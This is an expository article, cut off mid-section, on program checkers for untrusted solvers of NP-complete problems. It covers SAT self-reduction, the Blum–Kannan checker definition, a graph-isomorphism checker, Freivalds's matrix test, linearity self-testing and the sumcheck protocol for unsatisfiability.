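# Checking the answers of imperfect solvers for NP-complete problems

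## Why is a solver's "yes" easy to check and its "no" hard?

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables of a logical formula makes the whole formula true. It is one of many NP-complete problems, for which nobody has found an algorithm that is both fast and right on every input. Such problems are common in scheduling, routing and circuit design, so engineers use programs that do well on many inputs but not necessarily on all. Users of such a program therefore need a way to check whether its answer is right, with little computing power and without trusting the program.

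### Problems whose solutions anyone can test

An *instance* is one concrete input, such as a formula. A *decision problem* asks a yes-or-no question about each instance, such as whether the formula has a solution, and the matching *search problem* asks for the solution itself. The *solver* is the untrusted program. An algorithm counts as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. This convention is rough. Cook (2022) points out in *The P versus NP Problem*, the official description of the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problem, that no computer could ever run a program that needs n^100 steps on an input of length n, even when n is 10.

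The class P contains the decision problems that an efficient algorithm can solve. The class NP requires only that every "yes" instance has a *certificate*, a short piece of evidence that an efficient algorithm can test, and that "no" instances have none. Formally, there is an efficiently testable relation R and a fixed number k such that w is a "yes" instance exactly when some string y, of length at most |w|^k, satisfies R(w, y). For SAT, the certificate y is a satisfying assignment, and an algorithm tests it by substituting the values and evaluating the formula. *P, NP, and NP-Completeness* (Goldreich, 2008) describes the question of whether P equals NP as whether finding solutions is harder than checking them. Most complexity theorists believe it is, but none has proved it.

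*The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (Cook, 1971) shows that SAT can stand in for the rest of NP. Every problem in NP has a program that tests its certificates. An efficient translation turns an instance x into a formula that describes, step by step, a run of this program on x and an unknown certificate, with variables for the certificate's bits. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some certificate passes the test. A problem in NP is *NP-complete* if every other problem in NP can be translated into it efficiently. Richard Karp added 20 more natural examples a year later, and many hundreds are now known. A method for checking answers about formulas therefore works for all of these problems too, once they are translated into SAT.

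A small formula will serve as the example. It has three variables and three clauses, and a clause is true if at least one of its parts is:

(x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3) and (not x2 or not x3)

Setting x1 true, x2 false and x3 true satisfies the formula, because x1 being true satisfies the first clause, x3 being true satisfies the second, and x2 being false satisfies the third. The time needed to check an assignment grows only in proportion to the length of the formula, however long the solver took to find the assignment.

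### Getting the solution out of a yes-or-no solver

If a solver prints an assignment with its "yes", the user can check the answer directly. If it prints only "yes" or "no", the user can still extract a solution with just *oracle access*, meaning that they can submit instances and read the answers but cannot see how the program works. The method is *self-reduction*, which solves an instance by asking about smaller instances of the same problem. *Decision, search, and optimization problems; self reducibility* (Hadzilacos, 2025) describes the procedure for SAT.

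The user first submits the whole formula. If the answer is "yes", the user fixes x1 to true, simplifies, and submits what remains. Another "yes" means that x1 can stay true. A "no" means that x1 has to be false, since the formula has a solution and none of its solutions makes x1 true. The user keeps the right value and moves on to x2. On the running example a correct solver produces this sequence:

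| Submitted to the solver | What remains after simplifying | Answer | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| the formula itself | all three clauses | yes | a solution exists |
| x1 true | (x3) and (not x2 or not x3) | yes | x1 is true |
| x1 true, x2 true | (x3) and (not x3) | no | x2 is false |
| x1 true, x2 false, x3 true | nothing, every clause is true | yes | x3 is true |

That makes four questions for three variables, and n + 1 for n variables. The user's own work is one substitution per variable. (Hadzilacos tries false before true, which leads to this formula's only other solution, x1 false, x2 true and x3 false.) Every NP-complete problem has a procedure like this, though the details differ.

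The procedure is useful when the solver can be wrong, because the user finishes by substituting the assignment into the original formula, a test that doesn't rely on the solver. If the solver outputs "yes" for a formula that has no solution, the procedure ends in an assignment that fails this test, whatever the solver outputs afterwards.

This test can fail even when the solver's "yes" is correct. Suppose the solver answers the first two questions in the table correctly and then wrongly outputs "yes" for x1 and x2 both true. The user fixes x2 to true, gets a "no" for x3 true, and so sets x3 to false, which violates the second clause. The formula is satisfiable, but the user can't tell that from the failed test. The user can conclude only that at least one of the four answers was wrong, because four correct answers would have led to a solution. Confirming a "yes" this way requires the solver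 to be right on the smaller formulas as well as the original, or at least lucky on them.

### A "no" with nothing to test

Adding the clauses (not x1 or x2) and (x1 or not x2) to the example forces x1 and x2 to have the same value. The first clause of the original formula then makes both true, the second makes x3 true, and the third makes x3 false. So the enlarged formula is unsatisfiable, and a correct solver outputs "no".

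A "no" gives the user no assignment to substitute. With three variables, the user can show by hand that no assignment works, as above, or try all eight. With 100 variables there are more than 10^30 assignments, and a user who could try them all could solve the problem without the solver.

The obvious way to check a "no" by asking further questions does not work. If a "no" is correct, the formula must also get a "no" with x1 set to true and with x1 set to false, so the user can submit both versions, look for a contradiction, and then split each version again. Suppose the program answers "no" to every formula that still has a variable in it. If the original formula has a solution, setting the variables one at a time to that solution's values exposes the error, because the final formula is plainly true. But the user must know the solution to choose those values. If a formula in 100 variables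 has only one solution, setting the variables by coin flips finds it with probability 2^-100.

"Yes" and "no" differ in the evidence that supports them, not in the effort of solving. A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when its negation is a *tautology*, a formula true under every assignment, so a program that decides whether a formula is satisfiable also decides whether its negation is a tautology, once the answer is flipped. (Cook's 1971 paper states its main result for tautologies.) But flipping the answer does not turn a certificate for "yes" into a certificate for "no".

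The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" instances have short certificates, such as SAT with the answers swapped. SAT itself is also in coNP if every unsatisfiable formula has a short, easily checked proof that it is unsatisfiable. Cook and Reckhow's *On the Lengths of Proofs in the Propositional Calculus* proves that NP = coNP if and only if some proof system has a polynomial-length proof of every tautology. It defines a proof system as any efficient procedure that maps strings onto the tautologies, where each string is a proof of the formula it maps to. If a system with such short proofs exists, a proof that a formula's negation is a tautology certifies that the formula is unsatisfiable. Because SAT is NP-complete, these certificates also provide certificates for the "no" instances of every other problem in NP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, every tautology has a short certificate, and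 these certificates can serve as the proofs.

Because this definition allows many proof systems, showing that proofs in one textbook's system grow too long doesn't prove that NP ≠ coNP. Another system might have shorter proofs. Cook and Reckhow showed that in some systems, some tautologies have no short proofs, but they left the question open for the stronger systems found in most textbooks. NP ≠ coNP is therefore still a conjecture, and it is at least as hard to prove as P ≠ NP, which would follow from it.

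One reason to believe that NP and coNP differ is what their equality would imply for the *polynomial hierarchy*, a series of classes built on top of NP by adding further layers of "there is" and "for every". NP problems ask whether there is a y that passes a test. One level up, a problem may ask whether there is a y such that every z passes, for instance whether there is a shorter formula that agrees with a given one on every assignment. If NP equalled coNP, the hierarchy would collapse, meaning that every problem in it would be in NP. Researchers often treat such a collapse as a sign that the assumption leading to it is probably false. The survey *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2006) describes it as contradicting standard conjectures.

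Some "no" answers are still easy to justify. The five-clause formula above had a three-line proof. The conjecture is only that no system gives short proofs for all unsatisfiable formulas. Some problems in NP also have certificates for both answers. For example, the answer to "Does 91 have a divisor greater than 1 and smaller than 7?" is "no", and the factorisation 7 × 13 proves it. Anyone can multiply the two numbers, confirm that both are prime, and see that neither is below 7. Cook gives the general version of this problem as one that is unlikely to be NP-complete. If an NP-complete problem had such certificates for both answers, NP would equal coNP.

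We can also loosen what counts as a proof. A *randomised algorithm* flips coins and may err with small probability on any input. If it wrongly accepts with probability at most 1/2, requiring 20 independent runs to all accept pushes that probability below one in a million. In an *interactive proof*, the verifier is a randomised algorithm that exchanges messages with a powerful but untrusted prover. The verifier accepts true statements and, whatever the prover sends, almost never accepts false ones. Goldwasser's *On the Work of Madhu Sudan* recounts that researchers proposed such proof systems in the 1980s, partly for cryptography. They could convince us of a "no" that has no short written proof, though the prover may need far more power than any real solver has.

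### What a user might want to know

Someone who doubts a solver could ask for a proof that the program is right on every input, a statistic on how often it is right, or a check of one particular answer. People tend to confuse these requests, which require different kinds of work.

Program verification means proving that a program is always correct. A US National Science Foundation grant abstract, reproduced on the site Grantome, calls verification "hard to do", which is fair for large and heavily tuned software. Many solvers are *heuristics*, which are efficient and right on many instances but not guaranteed to be right on all. If a heuristic errs on any instance, no such proof can exist, even though its answer on the user's instance may be correct.

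Testing a solver on instances with known answers gives statistics about its accuracy, but these can be very misleading. If 990 out of 1,000 test formulas are unsatisfiable, a program that always prints "no" scores 99 per cent, yet it is wrong on every satisfiable formula. A more balanced test set fixes this problem, but the score still applies only to the distribution from which the test formulas came. Goldwasser raises the same difficulty about algorithms that provably do well on "average" instances, because it is unclear how to tell whether a given application produces such instances. Even a trustworthy score of 99.9 per cent means about a thousand wrong answers in a million, with nothing to show which answers are wrong.

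Nobody knows how good a heuristic could become. Cook observes that even if P ≠ NP, every NP problem might have an efficient algorithm that works on "most" inputs. This can't be true if *one-way functions* exist, because, as Bogdanov and Trevisan explain, some NP problems would then be hard on typical instances that an efficient program can generate. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm, given its output on a random input, finds an input that produces this output, except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large random primes is the usual candidate, since nobody knows an efficient way to recover the factors. Modern cryptography relies on the belief that one-way functions exist.

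Checking a single answer requires less than verifying the whole solver, and it gives a guarantee for that answer, which no statistic can. Another grant abstract on Grantome describes this as a probabilistic guarantee for the particular input on which the program ran, obtained by running the same program on related inputs. Such a procedure is called a program checker. Its value depends on two properties. *Soundness* means that a wrong answer gets through only with small probability, and *completeness* means that a right answer gets through, under stated conditions on the solver. A checker can trivially be sound by rejecting every answer or complete by accepting every answer, and a user with unlimited time could get both properties by trying all 2^n assignments. The difficulty is getting both quickly. For a "yes" on SAT, the self-reduction does this with n + 1 questions to the solver. It never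 accepts a wrong "yes", and it accepts a right one whenever the solver is also right on the smaller formulas. It provides no comparable check for a "no".

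## What is a program checker, and which problems have one?

For some problems other than SAT, asking the solver more questions can expose a wrong "no" as well as a wrong "yes", even though nobody knows a short certificate for a "no". In *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989), Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan worked out what such a procedure has to guarantee. Their standard example is deciding whether two networks have the same shape.

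### What the definition requires

A checker belongs to a problem and has to work for every program that claims to solve it. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, give Blum's original definition. The checker receives an instance I, a number k that sets how much confidence the user wants, and oracle access to a program P that always halts. It may flip coins and run P on any instances. It then outputs CORRECT or BUGGY, and for every P and every I it must meet two conditions:

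- *Completeness*: if P is right on all instances, the checker outputs CORRECT with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k.
- *Soundness*: if P is wrong on I, the checker outputs BUGGY with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k.

Neither condition covers a program P that is right on I but wrong on some other instance. *Designing Checkers for Programs that Run in Parallel* (Rubinfeld, 1996) points out that the checker may then output either verdict. So CORRECT is evidence only about P's answer on I, and BUGGY means that P has a bug somewhere, though its answer on I may be right.

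A checker that had to accept every right answer, however bad the program is elsewhere, would be more convenient, but for a yes-or-no problem it could also be used to solve the problem. Anyone could write a dummy program that outputs "yes" on I and "no" on everything else, run the checker on it with input I, and learn from the verdict whether "yes" is right for I. An efficient checker of this kind could therefore exist only for problems that are easy to solve anyway.

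The probabilities in the definition come from the checker's coin flips, and Rubinfeld stresses that they require no assumption about how the inputs are distributed. The guarantee therefore holds even if the user's instance is very unusual. But it covers only the checker's behavior, and the probability that an accepted answer is wrong also depends on how often the solver errs.

In some papers, such as *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011), the checker instead prints either the right answer or "fail". The difference is small, because a checker that accepts P's answer can print it.

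Kompella and Adleman list some practical advantages of checkers. A check covers the hardware and operating system as well as the program, since an error in any of them can produce a wrong answer. The same checker also works if someone replaces the program with another for the same problem. The disadvantage is the extra computation on every run.

### Why the checker can't just redo the work

Every problem that a computer can solve has a trivial checker, which runs a correct program and compares its answer with P's. This checker meets both conditions but is useless, because a user who has a program known to be correct doesn't need P. An untrusted second program would need checking too. Running P twice can reveal a temporary hardware fault, but a software bug will usually produce the same wrong answer both times.

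Blum and Kannan ruled this out by limiting the checker's running time, not counting the time P spends answering questions. Kompella and Adleman state the limit as o(T), where T is the time needed to solve the problem, so the checker's time must become a vanishing fraction of T as instances grow. Often T is unknown, and the checker's time is compared with that of the fastest known algorithm instead. A checker within this limit doesn't have enough time to run any known correct algorithm on the instance.

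Rubinfeld calls such a checker "quantifiably different" from a program for the problem. The limit matters because the checker may also have bugs, and it is less likely to share a mistake with the solver if the two work differently. A checker can meet the limit without being simple, but Rubinfeld observes that most checkers found by then seemed simpler than any program for the same problem.

Any polynomial-time checker meets the limit for NP-complete problems, because the best known algorithms need more than polynomial time on the hardest instances. The solver still takes time to answer the checker's questions, though. A checker that runs the solver 1,000 times on instances of the original size can make an answer take about 1,000 times as long.

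### Two graphs and a secret shuffle

A *graph* is a set of points, called vertices, with edges that join some pairs of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if relabelling the vertices of one turns it into the other. For example, the path 1–2–3–4 is isomorphic to the path 2–4–1–3. Neither is isomorphic to a star, in which one vertex is joined to the other three, although all three graphs have four vertices and three edges.

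A relabelling is a certificate for "isomorphic", since anyone can apply it and compare the edges. Nobody knows short certificates for "not isomorphic" that work for all pairs of graphs, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the problem. The checker first submits the two graphs, G and H, to the solver, and its next step depends on the answer.

**If the answer is "isomorphic"**, the checker extracts the relabelling by self-reduction:

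1. It attaches a marker to vertex 1 of G. The marker is a cluster of new vertices with edges between all of them, larger than the original graph, and one further edge connects it to vertex 1.
2. It attaches an identical marker to one vertex of H and submits the two marked graphs. Because nothing else in the graphs looks like the marker, they are isomorphic only if some relabelling of G into H sends vertex 1 to the marked vertex of H.
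3. If the answer is "not isomorphic", it tries the next vertex of H. If every vertex fails, it outputs BUGGY, because the solver has contradicted its first answer.
4. Once it finds a match, it keeps both markers and continues with vertex 2 of G, using a marker of a different size.
5. When it has matched all the vertices, it tests the relabelling on the original graphs. It outputs CORRECT if all the edges agree and BUGGY otherwise.

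For graphs with n vertices, this takes at most n(n + 1)/2 questions after the first one. A wrong answer of "isomorphic" cannot pass, because no valid relabelling exists.

**If the answer is "not isomorphic"**, the checker runs a number of rounds:

1. It flips a coin to choose G or H and relabels the chosen graph's vertices at random. Call the result K.
2. It submits G and K to the solver, without revealing the coin.
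3. If the coin chose G, the answer should be "isomorphic". If the coin chose H, the answer should be "not isomorphic", as it was for G and H. If the solver gives the other answer, the checker outputs BUGGY.

When G and H are not isomorphic, a correct solver passes every round. If they are isomorphic, the solver's first answer was wrong, and randomly relabelling G produces the same graphs, with the same probabilities, as randomly relabelling H. In the two-path example, a path can be labelled 1 to 4 in 12 ways, and each comes up with probability 1/12 whichever path the coin chose. K therefore contains no information about the coin, so the solver's answer matches the coin with probability 1/2. A false "no" passes 20 rounds with probability 1/2^20, which is less than one in a million.

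This checker easily catches a program that always outputs "no", although randomly splitting a formula could hardly ever expose such a program on SAT. Every round in which the coin chooses G exposes the program, because G is isomorphic to its relabelled copy. The checker rejects the program even when G and H are not isomorphic and its first answer was right, which the definition allows.

According to a research grant abstract on Grantome, the result is either quantifiable evidence that the program's answer is right or a proof that the program has a bug. Failing a step proves there is a bug because a correct program never fails any step. The abstract adds that similar techniques work for many problems about codes, matrices and Latin squares, which are grids where each symbol appears once in every row and column.

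*The central nature of the Hidden Subgroup problem* applies the same idea to a more abstract question. The values of a function f repeat according to a hidden group of symmetries, and the program has to decide whether this group contains anything besides the identity, the symmetry that changes nothing. If the program answers yes, the checker uses the program to find such a symmetry and tests it. If the program answers no, the checker picks a secret symmetry u, builds a new function from f and u, and tests whether the program can recover u. If "no" is wrong, the hidden group has two or more members, so at least two equally likely choices of u lead to the same new function, and the program can only guess which one the checker picked. After k repetitions, a wrong answer goes undetected with probability at most 1/2^k.

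### Checks that need no questions at all

Some answers contain enough information for the user to check them without running the solver again. Rusins Freivalds found a well-known example in the 1970s. Suppose a program multiplies two n × n matrices A and B and outputs a matrix C. Multiplying A and B again by the schoolbook method takes about n^3 multiplications, and even the best known algorithms take roughly n^2.37 time. Freivalds's test picks a vector r whose n entries are each 0 or 1 at random, and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes three matrix-vector multiplications, so the running time is proportional to n^2.

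If C is right, the two results always agree. If C is wrong, the matrix D = AB − C has a non-zero entry, say in row i and column j. The test misses the error only if Dr is zero in every row, including row i. With the other entries of r fixed, changing entry j from 0 to 1 changes row i of Dr by that non-zero entry of D, so at most one of the two values makes the row zero. The test therefore detects the error with probability at least 1/2.

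For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The correct product has rows (2, 1) and (4, 3). If the program outputs C with rows (2, 1) and (4, 5), then r = (1, 1) gives A(Br) = (3, 7) but Cr = (3, 9), which reveals the error. r = (0, 1) also reveals it, but (1, 0) and (0, 0) do not. When n is 1,000, 20 rounds take at most 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the schoolbook method.

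Freivalds's test accepts a correct product even if the program is wrong on all other matrices. This is more than the definition of a checker requires, and the test can do it because it never uses the program's other answers.

A checker may have to run a program on more inputs if the program prints only its final answer. One of Rubinfeld's examples is a program that adds up a list of numbers. If the program prints all the running totals, the checker only has to confirm that each total plus the next number gives the next total. If it prints only the final sum, the checker has to run it on the shorter lists to recover the missing totals, and an error on one of those lists can make the checker reject a correct sum. Neither check saves time on an ordinary computer, where adding up the list is just as quick. Rubinfeld was studying parallel machines, which can make all the comparisons at once but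 need more steps to add up longer lists.

### Checking, self-testing and self-correcting

Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld asked whether a user could confirm that a program is right on most inputs and then repair the remaining errors. Their simplest example involves functions that turn a string of bits into a single bit. Such a function f is *linear* if f(u) + f(v) = f(u + v) for all strings u and v, where 1 + 1 = 0 and strings are added position by position. *Linearity Testing* (Moshkovitz, 2016) shows that each linear function adds up the bits in some fixed set of positions.

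The linearity test picks u and v at random, runs the program on u, v and u + v, and rejects if the answers for u and v don't add up to the answer for u + v. A program's distance from linearity is the share of inputs on which it differs from the nearest linear function. Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues show in *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two* that, for functions with one-bit outputs, the probability of rejection is at least as large as this distance. Such a program that differs from every linear function on at least 10 per cent of inputs therefore passes 100 independent tests with probability below 1 in 30,000.

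A program can pass the test and still be wrong on a particular input. A program that is wrong on only one 100-bit string will almost certainly pass. So will a program that computes the wrong linear function, for instance by adding up the wrong positions. A *self-tester*, which estimates whether a program is right on most inputs, must therefore also check the program's answers against some facts about the intended function.

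A *self-corrector* uses a program that is right on most inputs to compute the right value on any chosen input x. For a linear function f, it picks a random string r, runs the program on x + r and on r, and adds the two answers, which gives f(x) if both are right. Whatever x is, each of the two strings is uniformly random on its own, so if the program is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, the sum is wrong with probability at most 2 per cent. The majority of 11 independent attempts is wrong with probability below one in ten million. Warmbrand's summary of the method in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (2003) is that a program that passes the test can then be corrected, and the user can choose the error probability for both steps.

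| Procedure | What it needs | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | any program and one input | a verdict on the answer for that input |
| Self-tester | any program | a verdict on whether it is right on most inputs |
| Self-corrector | a program that is right on most inputs, and one input | the right answer for that input |

A self-tester and a self-corrector together make a checker. To check the program's answer on an input x, the user tests the program, computes the corrected value for x, and compares that value with the program's answer. If the answer is wrong, either the program is wrong on many inputs and probably fails the test, or the corrected value is probably right and differs from the program's answer.

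Kompella and Adleman use a similar combination for modular exponentiation, the main operation in RSA encryption. The task is to compute the remainder when a^b is divided by m. The fastest method they knew takes a number of multiplications proportional to the number of binary digits in b. Their checker relies on the identity a^b × a^f = a^(b+f). If the program is right on at least 5/6 of the exponents but wrong on b, then for a random f its answers on f and b + f are probably both right, and they don't fit the wrong answer on b. (When m isn't prime, the checker needs some additional steps.)

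The checker must first confirm that the program is right on most exponents, but computing those powers itself would take too long. So it starts with very small exponents, which it can handle directly, and then doubles the number of digits at each stage, using answers on shorter exponents to test answers on longer ones. The number of questions grows with the number of doublings rather than the number of digits, and an exponent with 2,048 binary digits takes only 11 doublings.

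### Why the solver has to be a fixed function

The definition treats P as a fixed function, so its answer on an instance can't depend on what the checker submitted earlier. This is reasonable for ordinary software with bugs, because the user can restart the program before each question and fix any random seed. A language model that keeps earlier questions in its context doesn't fit the definition.

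Assuming that the program is a fixed function helps the checker because all the program's answers are determined before the checker flips any coins. The checker can compare answers to related questions and treat a mismatch as evidence of an error. *Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many* (2015) notes that Blum and Kannan characterised the problems that have checkers in terms of interactive proofs in which the prover must also be a fixed function.

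The linearity test fails if the program can remember its earlier answers. Such a program could output random bits for u and v and then output their sum when it receives u + v. It would pass every time without computing any linear function. The check for modular exponentiation has the same weakness. The program could answer wrongly on b and correctly on f, then output the product of those two answers for b + f.

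The graph isomorphism checker is more robust. Its argument uses the assumption only to show that the solver's answer on G and K can't depend on whether K came from G or from H. This holds for a fixed function because the coin flip isn't part of the input. It also holds for a program that stores earlier rounds, since each round uses a new coin flip and a new relabelling. But the program must not have access to the coin flip. If it could read the checker's memory, it could pass every round with a false "no". A program with memory could also give a different answer when the user submits G and H again later, so the verdict covers only the answer the checker received.

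Checkers also exist for problems at least as hard as SAT. *Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many* reports that research on interactive proofs produced checkers for the hardest problems in PSPACE and EXP. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and EXP is the class it can solve in exponential time. Both classes contain NP, but nobody knows whether SAT has a checker.

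## Can a checker confirm that a formula is unsatisfiable?

*Is Satisfiability Checkable?* (2004), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, listed whether SAT has a program checker among its author's favourite open questions, and Holenstein and Künzler (2018) still describe the question as open in *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*. A checker can confirm a "yes" by self-reduction. The difficulty is confirming a "no" with only coin flips and queries to a SAT solver.

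A proof that SAT has no checker would also prove that NP ≠ coNP. If NP = coNP, every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. Whether such a proof can begin with a given string of bits is then an NP question, so it can be translated into a formula and given to the solver. A checker could use the solver's answers to find a proof bit by bit, just as it finds a satisfying assignment, and then verify the proof without the solver. So until someone proves that NP ≠ coNP, any evidence against a checker has to rest on an unproven assumption.

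### A prover with no more power than the solver

An interactive proof normally puts no limit on the prover's computing power. Blum and Kannan's characterisation of checkable problems does limit it, and also requires the prover to be a fixed function. An honest prover must be able to compute each message efficiently if it can get answers to instances of the problem itself. According to Computational Complexity, a problem has a checker exactly when both the problem and its complement (the same problem with the yes and no answers swapped) have proofs of this kind.

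A checker built from two such proofs first asks the solver about the instance. It then runs the verifier for the answer it received, "yes" or "no", and uses the solver to compute the prover's messages. If the solver is right on every instance, it produces the honest prover's messages, so the verifier accepts. If the solver is wrong on this instance, the verifier is testing a false statement, which it almost never accepts, whatever messages it receives.

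For the other direction, suppose we have a checker. The verifier for "yes" instances runs it with the prover as the solver, and accepts if the prover answers "yes" and the checker outputs CORRECT. The verifier for "no" instances does the same with the answer "no".

A satisfying assignment proves that a formula is satisfiable, and a prover with a SAT solver can find one by self-reduction. SAT therefore has a checker exactly when unsatisfiable formulas have an interactive proof in which the honest prover needs only a SAT solver.

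### Proving that the number of solutions is zero

Interactive proofs of unsatisfiability exist. The best known is the *sumcheck protocol*, which Lund, Fortnow and colleagues introduced in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* and used to show that every problem in the polynomial hierarchy has an interactive proof. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) presents unsatisfiability as a special case of counting, in which the prover has to show that the number of satisfying assignments is 0.

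Take the formula x1 and (not x1 or x2) and (not x2). It is unsatisfiable, because x1 must be true, which forces x2 to be true, and the last clause forbids that. To turn the formula into a polynomial, write 1 for true and 0 for false, replace "not x" by 1 − x, and multiply wherever the formula has "and". The clause (not x1 or x2) is false only when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, so it becomes 1 − x1(1 − x2). The whole formula becomes

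x1 (1 − x1(1 − x2)) (1 − x2)

This polynomial equals 1 on every satisfying assignment and 0 on every other assignment. Its sum over all four assignments is therefore the number of solutions, which the prover says is 0. The protocol tests this claim one variable at a time:

1. The prover leaves x1 open, calls it X, and adds up the polynomial for x2 = 0 and x2 = 1. The result, and the first message, is X(1 − X). The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 sum to 0, as they should.
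2. The verifier picks a random number, say 3, and sends it to the prover. At X = 3 the first message has the value −6. The prover must now show that the sum over x2 is −6 when x1 is 3.
3. The prover sets x1 to 3, leaves x2 open, and sends 3(3X − 2)(1 − X). The values at 0 and 1 are −6 and 0, which sum to −6, so this message matches the previous one.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 5, where the second message has the value −156. It then puts x1 = 3 and x2 = 5 into the original polynomial, gets 3 × 13 × (−4) = −156, and accepts.

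Setting a logical variable to 3 has no meaning in the formula, but it makes cheating difficult. Suppose someone deletes the clause (not x2), so that making both variables true satisfies the formula, and a dishonest prover sends the same two messages as before. The honest first message would now be X(2 − X), whose values at 0 and 1 sum to 1. The false message X(1 − X) passes the check in step 1, but it agrees with the honest one only at X = 0. At 3 it gives −6 instead of −3, which leaves the prover with a false value for the remaining sum. The second message also passes its check, but it gives −156 at x2 = 5, while the new polynomial has the value 3 × 13 = 39 at x1 = 3 and x2 = 5, so the verifier rejects.

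A formula with n variables takes n rounds like these, and the verifier evaluates the original polynomial only once, at the end. To keep the numbers short, both sides work with remainders modulo a prime. If the prime is larger than 2^n, a positive number of solutions can't have remainder 0. *Non-Locality in Interactive Proofs* (2018) gives a version of this protocol for proving that a formula is a tautology.

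Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points. With n variables and m clauses, each message has degree at most m, so a false message goes undetected in a given round with probability at most m divided by the prime. Over the whole protocol, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most nm divided by the prime. For 100 variables and 400 clauses, this probability is below 1 in 10^25, and the verifier handles only about 400 coefficients per round.

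### Why a SAT solver can't obviously play the prover

The honest prover must do much more computation than the verifier. Its first message is a sum over 2^(n−1) assignments, and computing it directly takes about as long as trying every assignment.

A SAT solver doesn't seem to help the prover, because the prover has to count solutions. Adding the two clauses x1 and (not x1) to any formula F that doesn't contain x1 gives an unsatisfiable formula. The honest prover's first message for this new formula is N·X(1 − X), where N is the number of assignments that satisfy F. So any program that can play the honest prover can also count the solutions of any formula. A SAT solver shows only whether N is zero. Self-reduction finds one solution, but finding and excluding the solutions one by one could take 2^n steps. Randomised methods can use a SAT solver to estimate N to within a factor of two, but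 the message has to contain the exact number.

Exact counting is probably harder than SAT. Marshall, Aaronson and Dunjko (2024), in *Improved separation between quantum and classical computers for sampling and functional tasks*, cite Seinosuke Toda's theorem that a single exact count is enough to solve any problem in the polynomial hierarchy efficiently. If an efficient algorithm could count solutions by calling a SAT solver, the hierarchy would therefore collapse to its second level, and the levels above it would contain no additional problems.

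According to Computational Complexity, all the known proofs of unsatisfiability seem to need a prover that can count solutions, or at least compute the count modulo some fixed number, though a different proof might avoid this. It was an open question whether a prover at some higher level of the polynomial hierarchy would be enough, even though such a prover could be far more powerful than a SAT solver.

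### Why some harder problems have checkers

The hardest problems in PSPACE and EXP have checkers because a solver for such a problem can be used to compute the honest prover's messages. A prover with polynomial memory can add up exponentially many terms one at a time, since it only has to store the running total. Computing its messages is therefore a problem in PSPACE, and the checker can translate it into questions for a PSPACE solver. A PSPACE problem stays in PSPACE when "yes" and "no" are swapped, so the same method confirms both answers. For EXP, a related protocol has a prover that needs only exponential time.

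Greater difficulty doesn't always help. NEXP is a larger relative of NP in which certificates may be exponentially long. One of its hardest problems is Succinct 3SAT, where a small circuit describes an exponentially long formula and the question is whether that formula is satisfiable. *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* remarks that this problem doesn't seem to have a checker. *Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many* explains that any problem with a checker must be in both NEXP and coNEXP, the class with the answers swapped. Succinct 3SAT is in coNEXP only if the two classes are equal. Like SAT, it has certificates for one answer and no known equivalent for the other. (This limit doesn't rule out a checker for SAT, which is in both classes.)

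Computing the *permanent* of a square matrix is another problem that has a checker. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of these products. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Computing permanents is as hard as counting the solutions of a formula, but two properties of the permanent together make a checker possible.

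One is a self-reduction. The permanent of an n × n matrix is the sum, over the entries in the first row, of each entry times the permanent of a smaller matrix. The other is a *random self-reduction*, which computes the answer for any chosen instance from the answers for random ones. Let A be the matrix above and let R have rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). The permanent of A + tR is a polynomial in t of degree 2, so its values at three points determine it. At t = 1, 2 and 3 the values are 18, 28 and 40, so the polynomial is t^2 + 7t + 10. Its value at t = 0 is 10, the permanent of A. If R is random and all arithmetic is modulo a suitable prime, then A + R, A + 2R and A + 3R are each uniformly random matrices. A program that is right on all but a small share of matrices therefore gives the right permanent for A with high probability.

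The checker starts with 1 × 1 matrices, whose permanents it can read off. At each larger size, it tests the program's answers on random matrices by comparing them with the sum over smaller matrices, for which it can already correct the program's errors. As Holenstein and Künzler recount, Rubinfeld proved in 1990 that a problem has a checker if it can be reduced both to smaller instances of itself and to random ones. SAT can be reduced to smaller instances, so a reduction to random instances would show that it has a checker.

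### Evidence that SAT has no random self-reduction

Feigenbaum and Fortnow, in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, showed that SAT probably has no *non-adaptive* random self-reduction, meaning one that chooses all its questions before seeing any answers. An *adaptive* reduction can use earlier answers to choose later questions. Their definition allows the reduction to give a wrong result for up to a quarter of its coin-flip sequences. The random formulas it asks about may depend on one another and need not be uniformly distributed, but the distribution of each one, taken on its own, can depend only on the original formula's length.

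Their proof turns such a reduction into an interactive proof of unsatisfiability that doesn't require counting. Suppose the reduction asks k questions, and repetition has made its own errors negligible. Let p_i be the probability that the i-th question is a satisfiable formula. This probability is the same for all original formulas of a given length, so the verifier can have the k probabilities in advance as *advice*, meaning extra information that depends only on the length of the input. The proof then works as follows:

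1. The verifier chooses the coin flips for m = 9k^3 separate runs of the reduction and sends them to the prover.
2. The prover answers every question in every run, and gives a satisfying assignment with each "yes".
3. The verifier accepts if all the assignments are valid, every run leads to the result "unsatisfiable", and, for each i, the number of "yes" answers to the i-th question is more than p_i·m − 6k^2.

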